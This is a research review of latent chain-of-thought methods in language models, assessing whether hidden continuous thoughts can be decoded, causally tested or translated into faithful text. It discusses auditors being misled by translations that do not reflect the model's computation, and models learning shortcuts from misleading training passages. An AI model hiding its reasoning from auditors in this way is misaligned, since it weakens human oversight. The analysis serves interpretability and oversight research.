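If decoded steps come from the feedback of one thought into the next, they shouldn't appear in a model without that feedback. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests this with models based on GPT-2 Small. One control, called Pause-as-thought, went through the same training stages as Coconut but had filler tokens in place of the thoughts. These tokens are learned inputs that are the same for every question. The model processes them in parallel and never feeds a hidden state back to its first layer.

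The researchers projected the hidden states at the filler positions onto the vocabulary and compared the results with the written solutions. Overall, they recovered intermediate results from the filler positions more often than from CODI's thoughts. Coconut and a model trained on ordinary written chains also showed CODI's alternating pattern across positions, though less exactly. The researchers could read almost nothing in GPT-2 before training. In every model, the match between a position and the corresponding solution step was much weaker for later steps.

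The filler result shows that a model can do arithmetic over a row of identical, meaningless tokens, and that a vocabulary projection can partly reveal that arithmetic. Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in their much larger model, but nobody had trained that model to use them. The filler result also means that readable intermediate steps aren't evidence of continuous feedback. Nor do such steps predict accuracy, because the filler model scored 26.4% on arithmetic and CODI scored 41.8%.

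The controls also cast doubt on Hao and colleagues' interpretation of shifting probabilities on ProsQA as a search along several paths. The filler model produced the same shifts without feedback, and a version of Coconut with a different mixture of training stages reversed the pattern even though it kept the feedback.

These findings don't contradict the decoding results of Dilgren and Wiegreffe, since an intermediate result can be present in a model with or without feedback. But the controls show that a readable step doesn't establish a particular mechanism. Nobody ran the altered-question test on the filler model.

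### How far the answers depend on the thoughts

The removal test in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* barely affected Coconut on ProsQA but had a much larger effect on arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Arithmetic, intact | Arithmetic, removed | ProsQA, intact | ProsQA, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7 | 7.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Coconut, mixed stages | 30.8 | 39.1 | 96.0 | 91.8 |
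| CODI | 41.8 | 25.6 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Filler tokens | 26.4 | 21.4 | 95.4 | 95.6 |

Coconut clearly depends on its thoughts for arithmetic, but its score of 7.7% without them overstates how much. A GPT-2 model trained only on answers gets about 17%, so removing the thoughts must also have put Coconut in a situation it wasn't trained for. The version with mixed stages improved when its thoughts were removed, possibly because it had kept training on stages with written steps and so wrote its steps out instead.

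Patching gave similar results. The researchers ran each model on one question, ran it again on a question with a different answer, and then restored the original hidden states at chosen positions. They scored each patch as

$$\text{IE} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $D$ measures how far the model's output probabilities are from those of the original run. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original output, and 0 means that it did nothing. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts did nothing, while restoring the question brought the output back. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together worked better than any other patch in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. Restoring a single thought had only a small effect.

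The researchers also found the directions in each thought to which the model's error was most sensitive and amplified them by up to 100 times. On ProsQA, this changed the answers of both Coconut and the filler model much more than amplifying random directions did, even though neither model needed its thoughts to answer those questions. A thought the model doesn't need can therefore still change its answer when amplified enough in these directions, and the researchers conclude that influence is a matter of degree.

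### Readable steps and used steps

Liang and Pan offer the clearest case of a step that is readable in places where it may no longer matter. Their CODI model had only three layers, and its chains of calculation followed this rule:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

"Mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the first state is 3, the second is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the third is 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, which leaves 16. In this two-step problem, 13 corresponds to the bridge entity.

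Liang and Pan could read the bridge value from all six thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. They gave the model a wrong second input and patched in hidden states from the correct run. Patching at the marker that opens the latent mode restored every answer, while patching at the first thought restored about 80% and at the second about 70%. Patching at later thoughts restored none, although the value was just as readable there.

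In a second experiment, the researchers let the answer position see only one latent position at a time, and each of the first four thoughts could recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth thoughts can therefore supply the value, even though patching them alone had no effect. In the patching test, the earlier positions still held the wrong value, which probably determined the answer.

Longer chains were less readable. With four steps or more, only the last one or two intermediate values appeared in the thoughts, even in a chain of 31 steps. Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the past the model has to retain. Multiplication merges different states when the input shares a factor with 50, as 29 of the 49 possible inputs do. Multiplying by 10, for example, leaves only five possible remainders, so most differences between earlier states disappear. When a prime such as 41 replaced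 50, no states merged and the whole history mattered. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the readable values vanished from long chains. Liang and Pan got the same result with a second synthetic task in which they could set the amount of merging directly.

The order of the thoughts can also mislead a reader. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* reports experiments on Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters. The researchers set one thought at a time to zero and measured how much this changed the answer the model would give after each later thought. In written chains, each step mostly affected the next one. In latent models, the influence often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it tended to run directly from an early thought to the last. A decoded list could therefore get each step right, in order, and still misrepresent how the model got from one to another.

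Setting a single thought to zero changed 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic answers in several of the models, but mostly less than 10% of answers on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. Thoughts in the middle often mattered more than others. Stronger base models changed their answers less often.

### Steerable steps or placeholders

Two studies of larger models reach nearly opposite conclusions. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous thoughts as faithful, compressed and steerable versions of reasoning steps. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls them placeholders that encode little about the reasoning.

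Chang and colleagues studied Coconut and CODI with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map to turn a continuous thought into the hidden state at the end of the corresponding written step. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. When they projected thoughts onto the vocabulary, the top word was correct 38% of the time. They compared this rate with random words, not with a model that lacks continuous feedback. Some of the map's gain in similarity may also come from learning what all end-of-step hidden states have in common.

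They also trained a function to decrease from each position to the next, and report that it did so in 99% of cases. They take this as a sign of orderly progress towards the answer, but a function that detected only a thought's position, and nothing about its content, might decrease just as often.

Their causal tests produced smaller effects than their conclusions suggest:

| Change to the thoughts | Answers that changed |
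|---|---|
| Remove all | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early thought towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Push an early thought to make the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Insert the thoughts from another question | 2.5% |
| Insert a written chain from another question | 95.0% |

Removing every thought left nine in ten answers unchanged. The steering results are evidence that an early thought can affect the output, but the ProsQA experiment showed that thoughts a model doesn't need can also be steered. Chang and colleagues nevertheless claim that transplanted thoughts carry a reasoning plan from one question to another, because the output moved towards the other question's answer in 48.3% of cases, compared with 30.0% for written chains. If this measure counts how often that answer became more likely, 48.3% is about what random movement would produce.

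They then used small edits of this kind to improve accuracy without retraining. All 120 comparisons they report show gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points. That consistency suggests the gains aren't just sampling noise, but choosing the strength of each edit on the test questions could produce the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on PrOntoQA, with either Coconut or written chains of thought. They tested the models on MMLU exam questions and swapped the thoughts or chains between questions. Swapping written chains changed 53% to 75% of answers and reduced accuracy to between 24% and 43%. Swapping continuous thoughts changed only 8% to 23% of answers, and accuracy moved by no more than 3.4 points.

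In another test, they pushed hidden states away from a direction that a probe associated with harmful requests. On two Llama models, pushing the written chain altered the response as intended in 50% and 58% of cases, while pushing the continuous thoughts did so in 5% and 0%. On the other two models, the written chain was also hard to steer, with a success rate of about 12%. The written chain has an advantage in this test because it has many more positions to push than the five continuous thoughts.

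The two studies' results are much closer than their conclusions. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers in one study, and swapping them changed 8% to 23% in the other. Both found that written chains affect the answer far more. Much of the disagreement is about how to describe a modest effect, and whether successfully changing answers by intervening on the thoughts is evidence that the model ordinarily uses them.

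Differences in task explain most of the remaining disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained their models on PrOntoQA, which, unlike arithmetic, does little to make a model rely on its continuous thoughts, and then tested them on a different kind of question. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that every PrOntoQA problem can be solved without logic, by repeatedly moving to the linked category that the prompt mentions most often. The test method also affects the findings. Projection, probes and steering make thoughts look meaningful, while removing or swapping them shows that many answers hardly depend on them.

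### The missing evidence on factual questions

Almost none of this work used factual multi-hop questions. Apart from the tests on CommonsenseQA, the decoding and patching experiments used arithmetic, invented categories or synthetic calculations. Chang and colleagues tried their edits on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which requires knowing when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.5 points, but the scores don't show whether any thought contained a date.

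Forward chaining could be adapted to a question like the one about "Superstition". A tester could change the song to "Thriller" and check whether "Stevie" in a thought became "Michael". Dilgren and Wiegreffe require each step to depend on something in the question, and the song title satisfies that. They also require a small, known set of operations. Arithmetic has four, and anyone can calculate their results, whereas "singer of" and "mother of" are two of thousands of relations, and the tester would first have to ask the model which singer it associates with each song. The test would also need a control, because ordinary models already form a representation of Stevie Wonder at the song title, and a continuous thought could contain his name only because the model copied it from there.

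Zhang and colleagues studied shortcuts in the only experiment here that uses a standard multi-hop benchmark. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with Coconut on HotpotQA, using reasoning chains written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For one version of the training data, GPT-4o also wrote a passage about each question's correct answer, without saying that it was the answer. A model could then answer correctly by naming whatever the passage was about.

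The model trained with these passages scored nearly 100% when the test passage was about the correct answer, 13% when there was no passage, and almost 0% when the passage was about a wrong answer. The model trained without them scored slightly above 60% in all three cases. In a similar experiment on MMLU, the researchers made option C correct for 75% of the training questions. About 70% of the model's wrong answers were then C, up from about 30%.

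Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortcut to Coconut because of when it appeared. After the first pass through the HotpotQA data, in which the model still wrote its chains in words, the misleading passages accounted for about 20% of its answers. From the second pass on, when continuous thoughts began to replace the words, the share was close to 100%. But the second pass also gave the model more practice on data in which the shortcut always worked, so a model that kept writing its chains for all six passes might have learned the same shortcut. The main experiment didn't include such a model. The model trained on unaltered data rarely followed the misleading passages, so Coconut doesn't seem to create a dependence on them by itself.

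## Can a model be trained to translate its own latent thoughts?

A model can learn to turn its latent thoughts into sentences that resemble written reasoning, but nobody has yet shown that those sentences describe how it reached its answer. Four methods train models to do this, and on arithmetic they mostly score below written chain-of-thought. Their main tests use mathematics problems and questions about images, and none uses a multi-hop benchmark.

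### An answer loss and a translation loss

Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), the method in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, uses one model for both jobs. It first produces continuous thoughts and an answer, as Coconut does. The same model then receives the thoughts again, with an instruction to write out the reasoning they contain. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{ans}} = -\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a \mid x, z), \qquad L_{\text{CoT}} = -\frac{1}{|c|}\log p(c \mid z)$$

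Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the thoughts, $a$ the correct answer and $c$ the written chain, and bars denote length in tokens. On the "Superstition" question, the answer loss is low when the thoughts lead to "Lula", whatever form they take. The translation loss is low when the model can use the thoughts to write "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder." The sum doesn't require the model to get "Lula" from the same part of the thoughts that it translates.

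For text problems, training has two stages. In the first, each latent thought has to translate into one step of the chain of thought, and the model trains on later steps more often because they are harder. In the second, the model always produces six latent thoughts, which together have to translate into the whole chain.

### Separate translators

*SIM-CoT* adds a translation loss to existing methods such as Coconut and CODI. The translator, a second language model with the same architecture as the first, receives a single thought and has to write the matching step. For example, it must write the sentence about Stevie Wonder from the first thought alone. The error passes back through the translator into the thought and the model that produced it. A developer can drop the translator after training or keep it to read the thoughts.

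*Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Heima, which is built for questions about images and works in the opposite order. The model first learns to replace each stage of its written reasoning with one special token. The researchers then freeze it and train a separate translator for each stage. Each translator receives the question and the token's hidden state, but not the image. Because the reasoning model is frozen, training the translators can't make its thoughts any more readable.

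In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the vectors with codes, a method they call Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR). DLR turns a written chain into an image. A network built for reading documents compresses the image into a few vectors and matches each one to the nearest of 10,000 codes. A decoder learns to recover the text from the codes. The language model then learns to write the codes, followed by the answer, much as it would write words. Each code therefore starts out tied to written reasoning, whereas the symbols in Abstract Chain-of-Thought start with no meaning.

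The decoder keeps training while the language model learns to write codes, but a stop-gradient prevents the decoder's errors from changing the language model. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and gives a smaller reward when another language model, shown the question and the decoded text, also reaches the correct answer.

### Accuracy and cost

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Each row compares a latent method with written chain-of-thought on the same base model.

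| Method | Base model | Latent | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELR | Llama-3.2-1B | 42.5 | 64.1 |
| SIM-CoT with Coconut | GPT-2 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | Llama-3.2-1B | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| SIM-CoT with CODI | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| DLR | Llama-3.2-1B | 43.4 | 54.1 |
| DLR | Qwen3-4B | 62.2 | 83.1 |

SIM-CoT comes closest, but it beats the written chain only on GPT-2, whose written reasoning is poor. With a 2-billion-parameter model, DLR beat a written chain by 34.0% to 29.2% on harder mathematics problems and barely beat it, by 67.7% to 67.3%, on SVAMP, another set of word problems. But only DLR had reinforcement learning, and before that stage it scored 29.4% on the harder problems, about the same as the written chain.

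*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* attributes SELR's 22-point deficit to its smaller reasoning budget of six thoughts against more than 150 written tokens. When the researchers stopped the written chain after six tokens, its score fell to 10.3%. That is a weak comparison, because the model had learned to write whole chains and six tokens hardly cover one equation. A model trained to write very short chains would be a better one. (The 150 tokens are also hard to square with *SIM-CoT*, which counts about 25 per written chain with the same dataset and base model.)

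On questions about images, SELR averaged 63.7% over six benchmarks with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The unmodified model scored 62.9%, the same model trained to write chains of thought scored 61.3%, and a version of Heima scored 60.9%. SELR beat the model trained to write chains of thought, but that training had lowered the model's score. The lay summary published with *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* claims that SELR matches or beats text-based reasoning on "vision and math benchmarks", but the arithmetic scores contradict the claim about math.

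SELR took 0.81 seconds per question on one of the image benchmarks, compared with 7.05 for the written chain, but this doesn't include translating the thoughts. A translation takes about as many tokens as a written chain, so the saving largely disappears if someone wants to read the reasoning behind every answer. The saving remains if an auditor reads the reasoning behind only a small sample of answers, or only those that look suspicious.

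The methods also differ in what they require beyond the reasoning model. SELR needs no second network. The Heima set-up used for comparison has three translators of 8 billion parameters each, and SIM-CoT trains a second model alongside the first. DLR needs about a million chains turned into images before the language model can start learning. All of them need written chains to learn from. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* points out that a separate translator's training signal no longer passes through the output layer that produces the answer, which is a further drawback.

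### How good the translations are

The image dataset splits each chain into a summary restating the question, a caption describing the picture, and the reasoning itself. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how closely SELR's translations matched the original text, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). The summaries averaged about 4.3, the captions 3.3 and the reasoning 3.4. Heima's translators scored 4.1, 2.7 and 3.2. A score of 3 allows significant factual errors or missing details, so the typical translation of the reasoning is on the right topic but gets some of the content wrong.

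These scores measure resemblance to a reference chain, so they would be just as high if the model had reached its answer some other way.

Chang, Liu and colleagues give examples of DLR's decoded text but no overall score. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoded text has the correct calculations, 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but gives the distance in miles. In another, about Eliza's wages, the decoded text has the right sums but the name Ethan instead of Eliza. A third has the name Tom at the start and Sarah at the end.

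The researchers call such errors inconsequential because the arithmetic survives. On a two-hop question, however, the intermediate step is often a name. A translator that replaces Eliza with Ethan might also replace Stevie Wonder with Michael Jackson, and an auditor would then blame the model for a mistake it hadn't made. In another example, about a lemon tree that yields 2,256,855 lemons a year, even the arithmetic is wrong. The decoded text multiplies 90 by $1.50, which is irrelevant to the problem, yet the model gives the correct answer of one year. Either the translation failed or the codes never contained a solution.

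### A plausible translation that ignores the thoughts

A translator that sees the question may be able to write a good chain without reading the latent thoughts. For example, most language models could explain the reasoning behind "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with a sentence about Stevie Wonder that is true, readable and similar to the reference chain.

A tester can tell the two cases apart by hiding the question from the translator or by giving it the thoughts from a different question, such as one with the same wording but about "Thriller".

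| What the translator receives | Singer named if it reads the thoughts | Singer named if it relies on the question |
|---|---|---|
| "Superstition" question, its own thoughts | Stevie Wonder | Stevie Wonder |
| "Superstition" question, "Thriller" thoughts | Michael Jackson | Stevie Wonder |
| No question, "Superstition" thoughts | Stevie Wonder | None, or a guess |

The swap also gives a measure of how much the thoughts contribute:

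$$\Delta = \log p(c \mid x, z) - \log p(c \mid x, z')$$

Here $z'$ stands for the thoughts from the other question. If $\Delta$ is close to zero over many questions, the translator is about as likely to write the correct chain when given the wrong thoughts as when given the right ones, so it isn't using the thoughts.

SELR, SIM-CoT and DLR all hide the question from the translator, during and after training. That probably explains how Eliza became Ethan, since a translator that could see the question would have copied her name. Heima shows its translators the question and hides only the image. In one example, the question asks for the make of a car, and the translation adds that the car has a black exterior and a BMW badge. Some of this visual information must come from the token, unless the translator guessed correctly. But a good summary doesn't show that the token carries information,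 because the translator can copy it from the question. *Efficient Reasoning with Hidden Thinking*, in a later version of its abstract, takes Heima's coherent translations as a sign that compression loses little information. That doesn't follow unless the translations get worse when the token is missing or wrong.

Neither *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* nor Chang, Liu and colleagues report giving the translator another question's thoughts, and the main experiments in *SIM-CoT* don't include this test. Ouali and colleagues, whose method FLaRe also has a decoder, did swap thoughts between questions, but they checked whether the answer changed, not whether the translation did.

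The objection also applies to DLR's reward for useful translations. The language model that judges the decoded text is also given the question, so it may solve the problem itself and reward a translation that contributed nothing. Including this reward raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%, but the gain doesn't show that the translations became more faithful.

### Why hiding the question may not be enough

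The latent thoughts can encode the question itself. SELR's training encourages this, because the translator needs the names and numbers from the problem to reproduce the chain of thought. Like a probe, the translator could then produce "Stevie Wonder" from the song title alone, even if the model never identified him while answering.

*Think in Latent, Explain in Language* includes a problem in which Tom's ship sails at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour. The task is to find how long the return takes. The translation correctly gives 4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30, and 30 / 6 = 5, but the model's answer was 2. The latent thoughts must have contained at least the numbers in the problem. Perhaps they also contained the solution and the model failed to use it, or perhaps the model solved the problem only while translating.

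Wrong answers therefore reveal the most about whether a translation is faithful. If the model answers "Katherine" to the "Superstition" question because it confused the two singers, a faithful translation should name Michael Jackson. A translator trained only on correct chains may still write "Stevie Wonder", and the auditor would see sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer that it doesn't explain.

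In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, GPT-4o rated how well the translated reasoning agreed with the model's final answer, from 0 to 1. For the best version of SELR, the average was 0.53 for correct answers and 0.24 for incorrect ones. The researchers take this gap as evidence that the translations reflect genuine reasoning, but it is at least as strong evidence that they don't. Faithful translations would agree with wrong answers too, because they would contain the mistakes that led to them. A translator that tends to write correct reasoning, regardless of the model's latent reasoning, would produce this gap because its translations would agree with correct answers and disagree with wrong ones.

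The SELR paper also argues that using one model to both reason and translate keeps the explanation closer to the computation. On one image benchmark, SELR's agreement score was 0.21 and Heima's was 0.17, both low. Sharing weights may also make the translations harder to check. With a separate translator, a tester could teach the reasoning model an invented fact, such as the singer of a song that doesn't exist, and keep it from the translator. If the translator then named the singer, the name must have come from the latent thoughts. A model that translates its own thoughts would already know the singer, so the same test couldn't show whether the name came from those thoughts.

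### Whether the training changes the thoughts

The best reply to the objection is that the translation loss changes the thoughts themselves. If a thought has to translate to "Stevie Wonder", training pushes the model to encode that name in the thought, where the model can use it to find Lula. This reply doesn't apply to Heima, which freezes the reasoning model while the translators train. It applies only partly to DLR, because the codes get their meaning before the language model starts to use them.

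*SIM-CoT* provides the strongest evidence. Adding the translation loss raised Coconut's GSM8K score by 8.2 points with GPT-2 and 9.0 with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. CODI, which already learns to match the hidden states of a written chain, gained between 0.6 and 3.4 points. When the researchers gave Coconut more thoughts without this loss, its score fell to 12.5% in one run with five thoughts. The thoughts in that run had become nearly identical, and projecting them onto the vocabulary produced mostly numbers and almost no addition or multiplication signs. With the translation loss, training stayed stable with up to eight thoughts.

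SELR's own comparisons are less clear. Removing the translation loss from its one-stage version lowered the GSM8K score from 35.0% to 34.0%, a difference of 14 problems out of 1,319. In the two-stage version, removing the step-by-step loss from the first stage lowered the GSM8K score by 4.5 points but raised the SVAMP score by three. The loss seems to help more on images, where the average was 61.5% without it and 63.7% with it.

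These gains show that learning to translate can make a model more accurate, but not that the answer comes from the readable content. The translation loss also adjusts the weights that process the question, so the model might improve even if its answers didn't depend on its latent thoughts, much as Coconut's training stages improved direct answers on the logic problems. A single vector could also hold the readable content and the basis for the answer separately. Some of its numbers could encode "Stevie Wonder" for the translator while others lead to the answer "Lula", and both losses would be low.

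To settle this, an auditor would have to patch in the thoughts from the "Thriller" question and check both the translation and the answer. If the translation changed to Michael Jackson but the answer stayed "Lula", the translation would accurately describe the thoughts but wouldn't explain the answer. Editing the translation wouldn't settle the question, because the model never reads it.

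## Does hidden computation do anything on multi-hop questions that words cannot?

There is no good evidence yet that hidden computation does anything on two-hop questions that a short written note couldn't do. The strongest argument to the contrary depends on four claims: a vector can carry more than a word, some problems need that extra capacity, training teaches models to use it, and multi-hop questions are among those problems. The last claim is false for questions with a single bridge entity, so the argument fails for them. The case is stronger for models that repeat their layers, because repetition can help a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

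### How much a vector can hold

The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model used in the two-hop tests of Thinking States has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so each token it chooses conveys about 17 bits. Its hidden state has 1,536 numbers, which at 16 bits each could hold 24,576 bits, about 1,400 times as much. Zhu, Peng and colleagues, who make the bandwidth argument in their survey, add that a model that skips the conversion into words might reason in ways that have no natural expression in language.

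The bit count is weak evidence that models do this. Most of those bits make no difference to the layers that read the vector. For example, changing the last digit of one number almost never changes the answer. The model must also learn in training to write information into the vector on one pass and read it on the next. When Liang and Pan examined the six thoughts of their small CODI model, they could usually find only the last one or two results of a longer calculation.

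The comparison also understates how much information written tokens can carry. The 17-bit limit applies only to what re-enters the lowest layer at each step. Twenty written tokens can carry up to 340 bits, and later positions can also attend to each token's hidden states at every layer.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) measured how much of this capacity ordinary models use with Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. Soft Thinking gives the model an average of many token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token, instead of a single token's embedding. In QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the entropy of these weights averaged 0.18 nats. A 96-to-4 split between two tokens has about the same entropy, so the mixture was nearly always dominated by a single token. When the researchers replaced the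 mixture with that token alone, the hidden states barely changed (average cosine similarity 0.996).

When the model did split its probability between tokens, they were often prepositions or punctuation marks. Mixing such tokens, for example two kinds of bracket, does not help identify who sang "Superstition".

The researchers also gave Pythia-1B, a small open model, equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. Its predictions still narrowed sharply toward one token in the last layers, whereas those of a copy with random weights stayed spread out. The narrowing developed gradually over training, which suggests that it results from learning to predict the next word. This test measures only the information that corresponds to words, so the vector may have kept other information.

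### Several paths in one vector

The best theoretical case for continuous thoughts concerns search. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, consider a prompt that lists one-way links between points and asks which of two candidates a starting point leads to. ProsQA is a problem of this kind. They prove that a two-layer model can solve it with thoughts of the form

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

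where $V_c$ is the set of points within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$ is the embedding of point $v$. Each thought is thus an equal mixture of every point reached so far, which the researchers call a superposition.

The first layer copies the names of each link's two endpoints onto that link's marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at a point it already contains, and adds the points where those links end. A filter then removes small stray weights and makes the rest equal. After enough steps to cross the graph, the model compares the two candidates with the final thought and picks the stronger match.

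The number of latent thoughts needed grows with the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between two connected points. The best method known for a written chain in a model of fixed depth needs on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ points. For a graph with 100 points and a diameter of five, that means about five latent thoughts compared with roughly 10,000 written tokens. But nobody has proved that a written chain needs that many steps, and Zhu, Hao and colleagues leave that question to future work.

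Their proof also assumes that all token embeddings are perpendicular to one another. This requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, but the Qwen model has about 150,000 tokens and only 1,536 dimensions. Nearly perpendicular embeddings would fit in fewer dimensions, as the researchers point out, but then the points in a mixture begin to interfere with one another.

In their experiment, a two-layer model trained from scratch on ProsQA problems was almost always right with continuous thoughts. It scored about 75% with a written chain or no chain, and a 12-layer model with a written chain scored 83%, where guessing would give 50%. The written chains in the training data followed only the path to the answer, so they gave the models no examples of listing alternatives or turning back from a dead end. The experiment therefore compares a parallel search with a written guess at each fork, and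 a written search might have done better.

*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) partly explains why training produces such mixtures. It analyses a simplified two-layer model and shows that the strength of the model's local search stays bounded during training, so the model keeps some weight on several branches instead of putting it all on one.

### When latent steps need fewer rounds

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2025) treat a problem as a network of operations. The network's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest series in which each operation needs the result of the one before. They prove that a written chain can solve the problem in a number of steps proportional to the network's size, and that a latent model can solve it in a number proportional to the network's depth.

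Adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions. A written chain can do these one at a time, while a latent model could add the numbers in pairs, doing 32 additions at once, then 16, and so on, finishing in six rounds.

The latent model must be big enough to do all 32 additions at the same time. In the proof, the number of parameters grows with the size of the problem, and the model can be different for each input length. Xu and Sato also prove that latent models can solve strictly more problems than written chains when both are limited to the same small number of steps (a power of the logarithm of the input length). This result depends on a standard but unproven assumption about how much more circuits can compute when they are deeper.

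Writing also has an advantage. The model samples each written token, so it can run random trials and estimate a quantity from them, while the latent steps in this analysis are deterministic. Under another unproven assumption, this makes some counting problems feasible with a written chain but not with latent steps. On a two-hop question, sampling several chains might produce two different singers, and a reader would see from the disagreement that the answer was uncertain.

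Xu and Sato tested the theory by training small models on four algorithmic tasks. They tested latent reasoning with looped models, which run the same layers several times, because these were easier to train than Coconut. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 32 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a series of group operations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
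| Graph connectivity | 95.8 | 99.0 | 88.2 | 100.0 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 99.4 | 99.7 | 48.2 | 82.5 |
| Edit distance between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

The looped models needed far fewer rounds, but written chains given 64 steps did as well or better on every task except arithmetic. Each loop also takes more computation than a written step because it recomputes the whole sequence, although Xu and Sato argue that the two take about the same time on modern hardware.

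The question mother(singer(Superstition)) takes two lookups, and the second can't begin until the first has finished, so its size and depth are both two. Under this theory, latent reasoning has no advantage on the question because none of the work can be done in parallel.

### Whether training finds the search

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether models learn such a search in training, using Coconut with GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Removing the latent thoughts lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one point, in line with the earlier finding that models can skip them on this dataset. They also tracked which category each model favoured at each step. With a written chain, the model favoured the correct next category and reached the final answer last, whereas with Coconut it favoured the final answer from the start. The Coconut model had apparently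 found the answer while processing the question and kept it through the later steps.

Models that began with random weights behaved differently when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained them on a simplified ProsQA with only 40 tokens. Their latent thoughts gave most weight to the correct next point but kept some on its neighbours, as the theory predicts. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model and from 91.2% to 34.1% in a 12-layer one.

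Those low scores overstate how much the search contributes. Guessing between the two candidates would score about 50%, so a score of 13.8% means the model usually named neither. It had been trained to name the first point on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. Without any thoughts, it may have named a point too early on the path.

Width mattered more than depth. The researchers compared models with about 15 million parameters each, averaging over three training runs.

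| Layers | Numbers per hidden state | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 | 30.9 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 | 39.7 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 | 73.2 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 | 70.0 |

The narrow, deep models were less accurate and hardly used their thoughts. The need for perpendicular embeddings doesn't explain this, since 320 dimensions are more than enough for 40 tokens. Perhaps deeper models learn a shortcut more easily during training.

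Training can therefore produce something like a parallel search, at least in small models that learn nothing else. The probability patterns alone are weak evidence of such a search, because *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found similar patterns in a model without continuous feedback. But a model that answers questions about Stevie Wonder has to learn about him first, usually from ordinary text. In the experiments that started from models already trained on such text, Coconut's training produced a shortcut. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues didn't test continuous thoughts trained by reinforcement learning, which might give different results.

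### One bridge entity or sixty-four

A single bridge entity takes very little capacity to represent. Identifying one person among ten million takes about 23 bits, and two tokens can carry 34 bits. "Stevie Wonder" fits in a few tokens, and the other 24,000 or so bits of the hidden vector are not needed for the question.

Other questions have many candidate bridges. Suppose 64 singers have recorded a song, and the question is which of them has a mother born in Paris. A written chain that uses ten tokens per singer needs 640 tokens. If superposition worked, a model could hold all 64 singers in one latent thought and look up their mothers in the next, which would take far fewer steps.

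Identifying 64 people takes about 1,500 bits, well within the nominal 24,576. Whether the model could read the names back is another matter. In the construction of Zhu, Hao and colleagues, a single name has a weight of 1, while each of 64 names has a weight of $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. If the Qwen model's 150,000 tokens pointed in random directions, a typical wrong one would overlap with the mixture by about $1/\sqrt{1536} \approx 0.026$, purely by chance. The largest such overlap among all of them would be about 0.125, so the strongest wrong name would look just like a right one. In general, the names stand out only if

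$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} > \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N < \frac{d}{2 \ln V} \approx \frac{1536}{23.8} \approx 64$$

where $N$ is the number of names, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $d$ the width of the vector. By this rough estimate, a vector with room for 1,400 tokens' worth of bits can hold a few dozen readable names. A trained code could do better than random directions. The limit is also looser when the question offers two candidates, because the model then has to check only those two.

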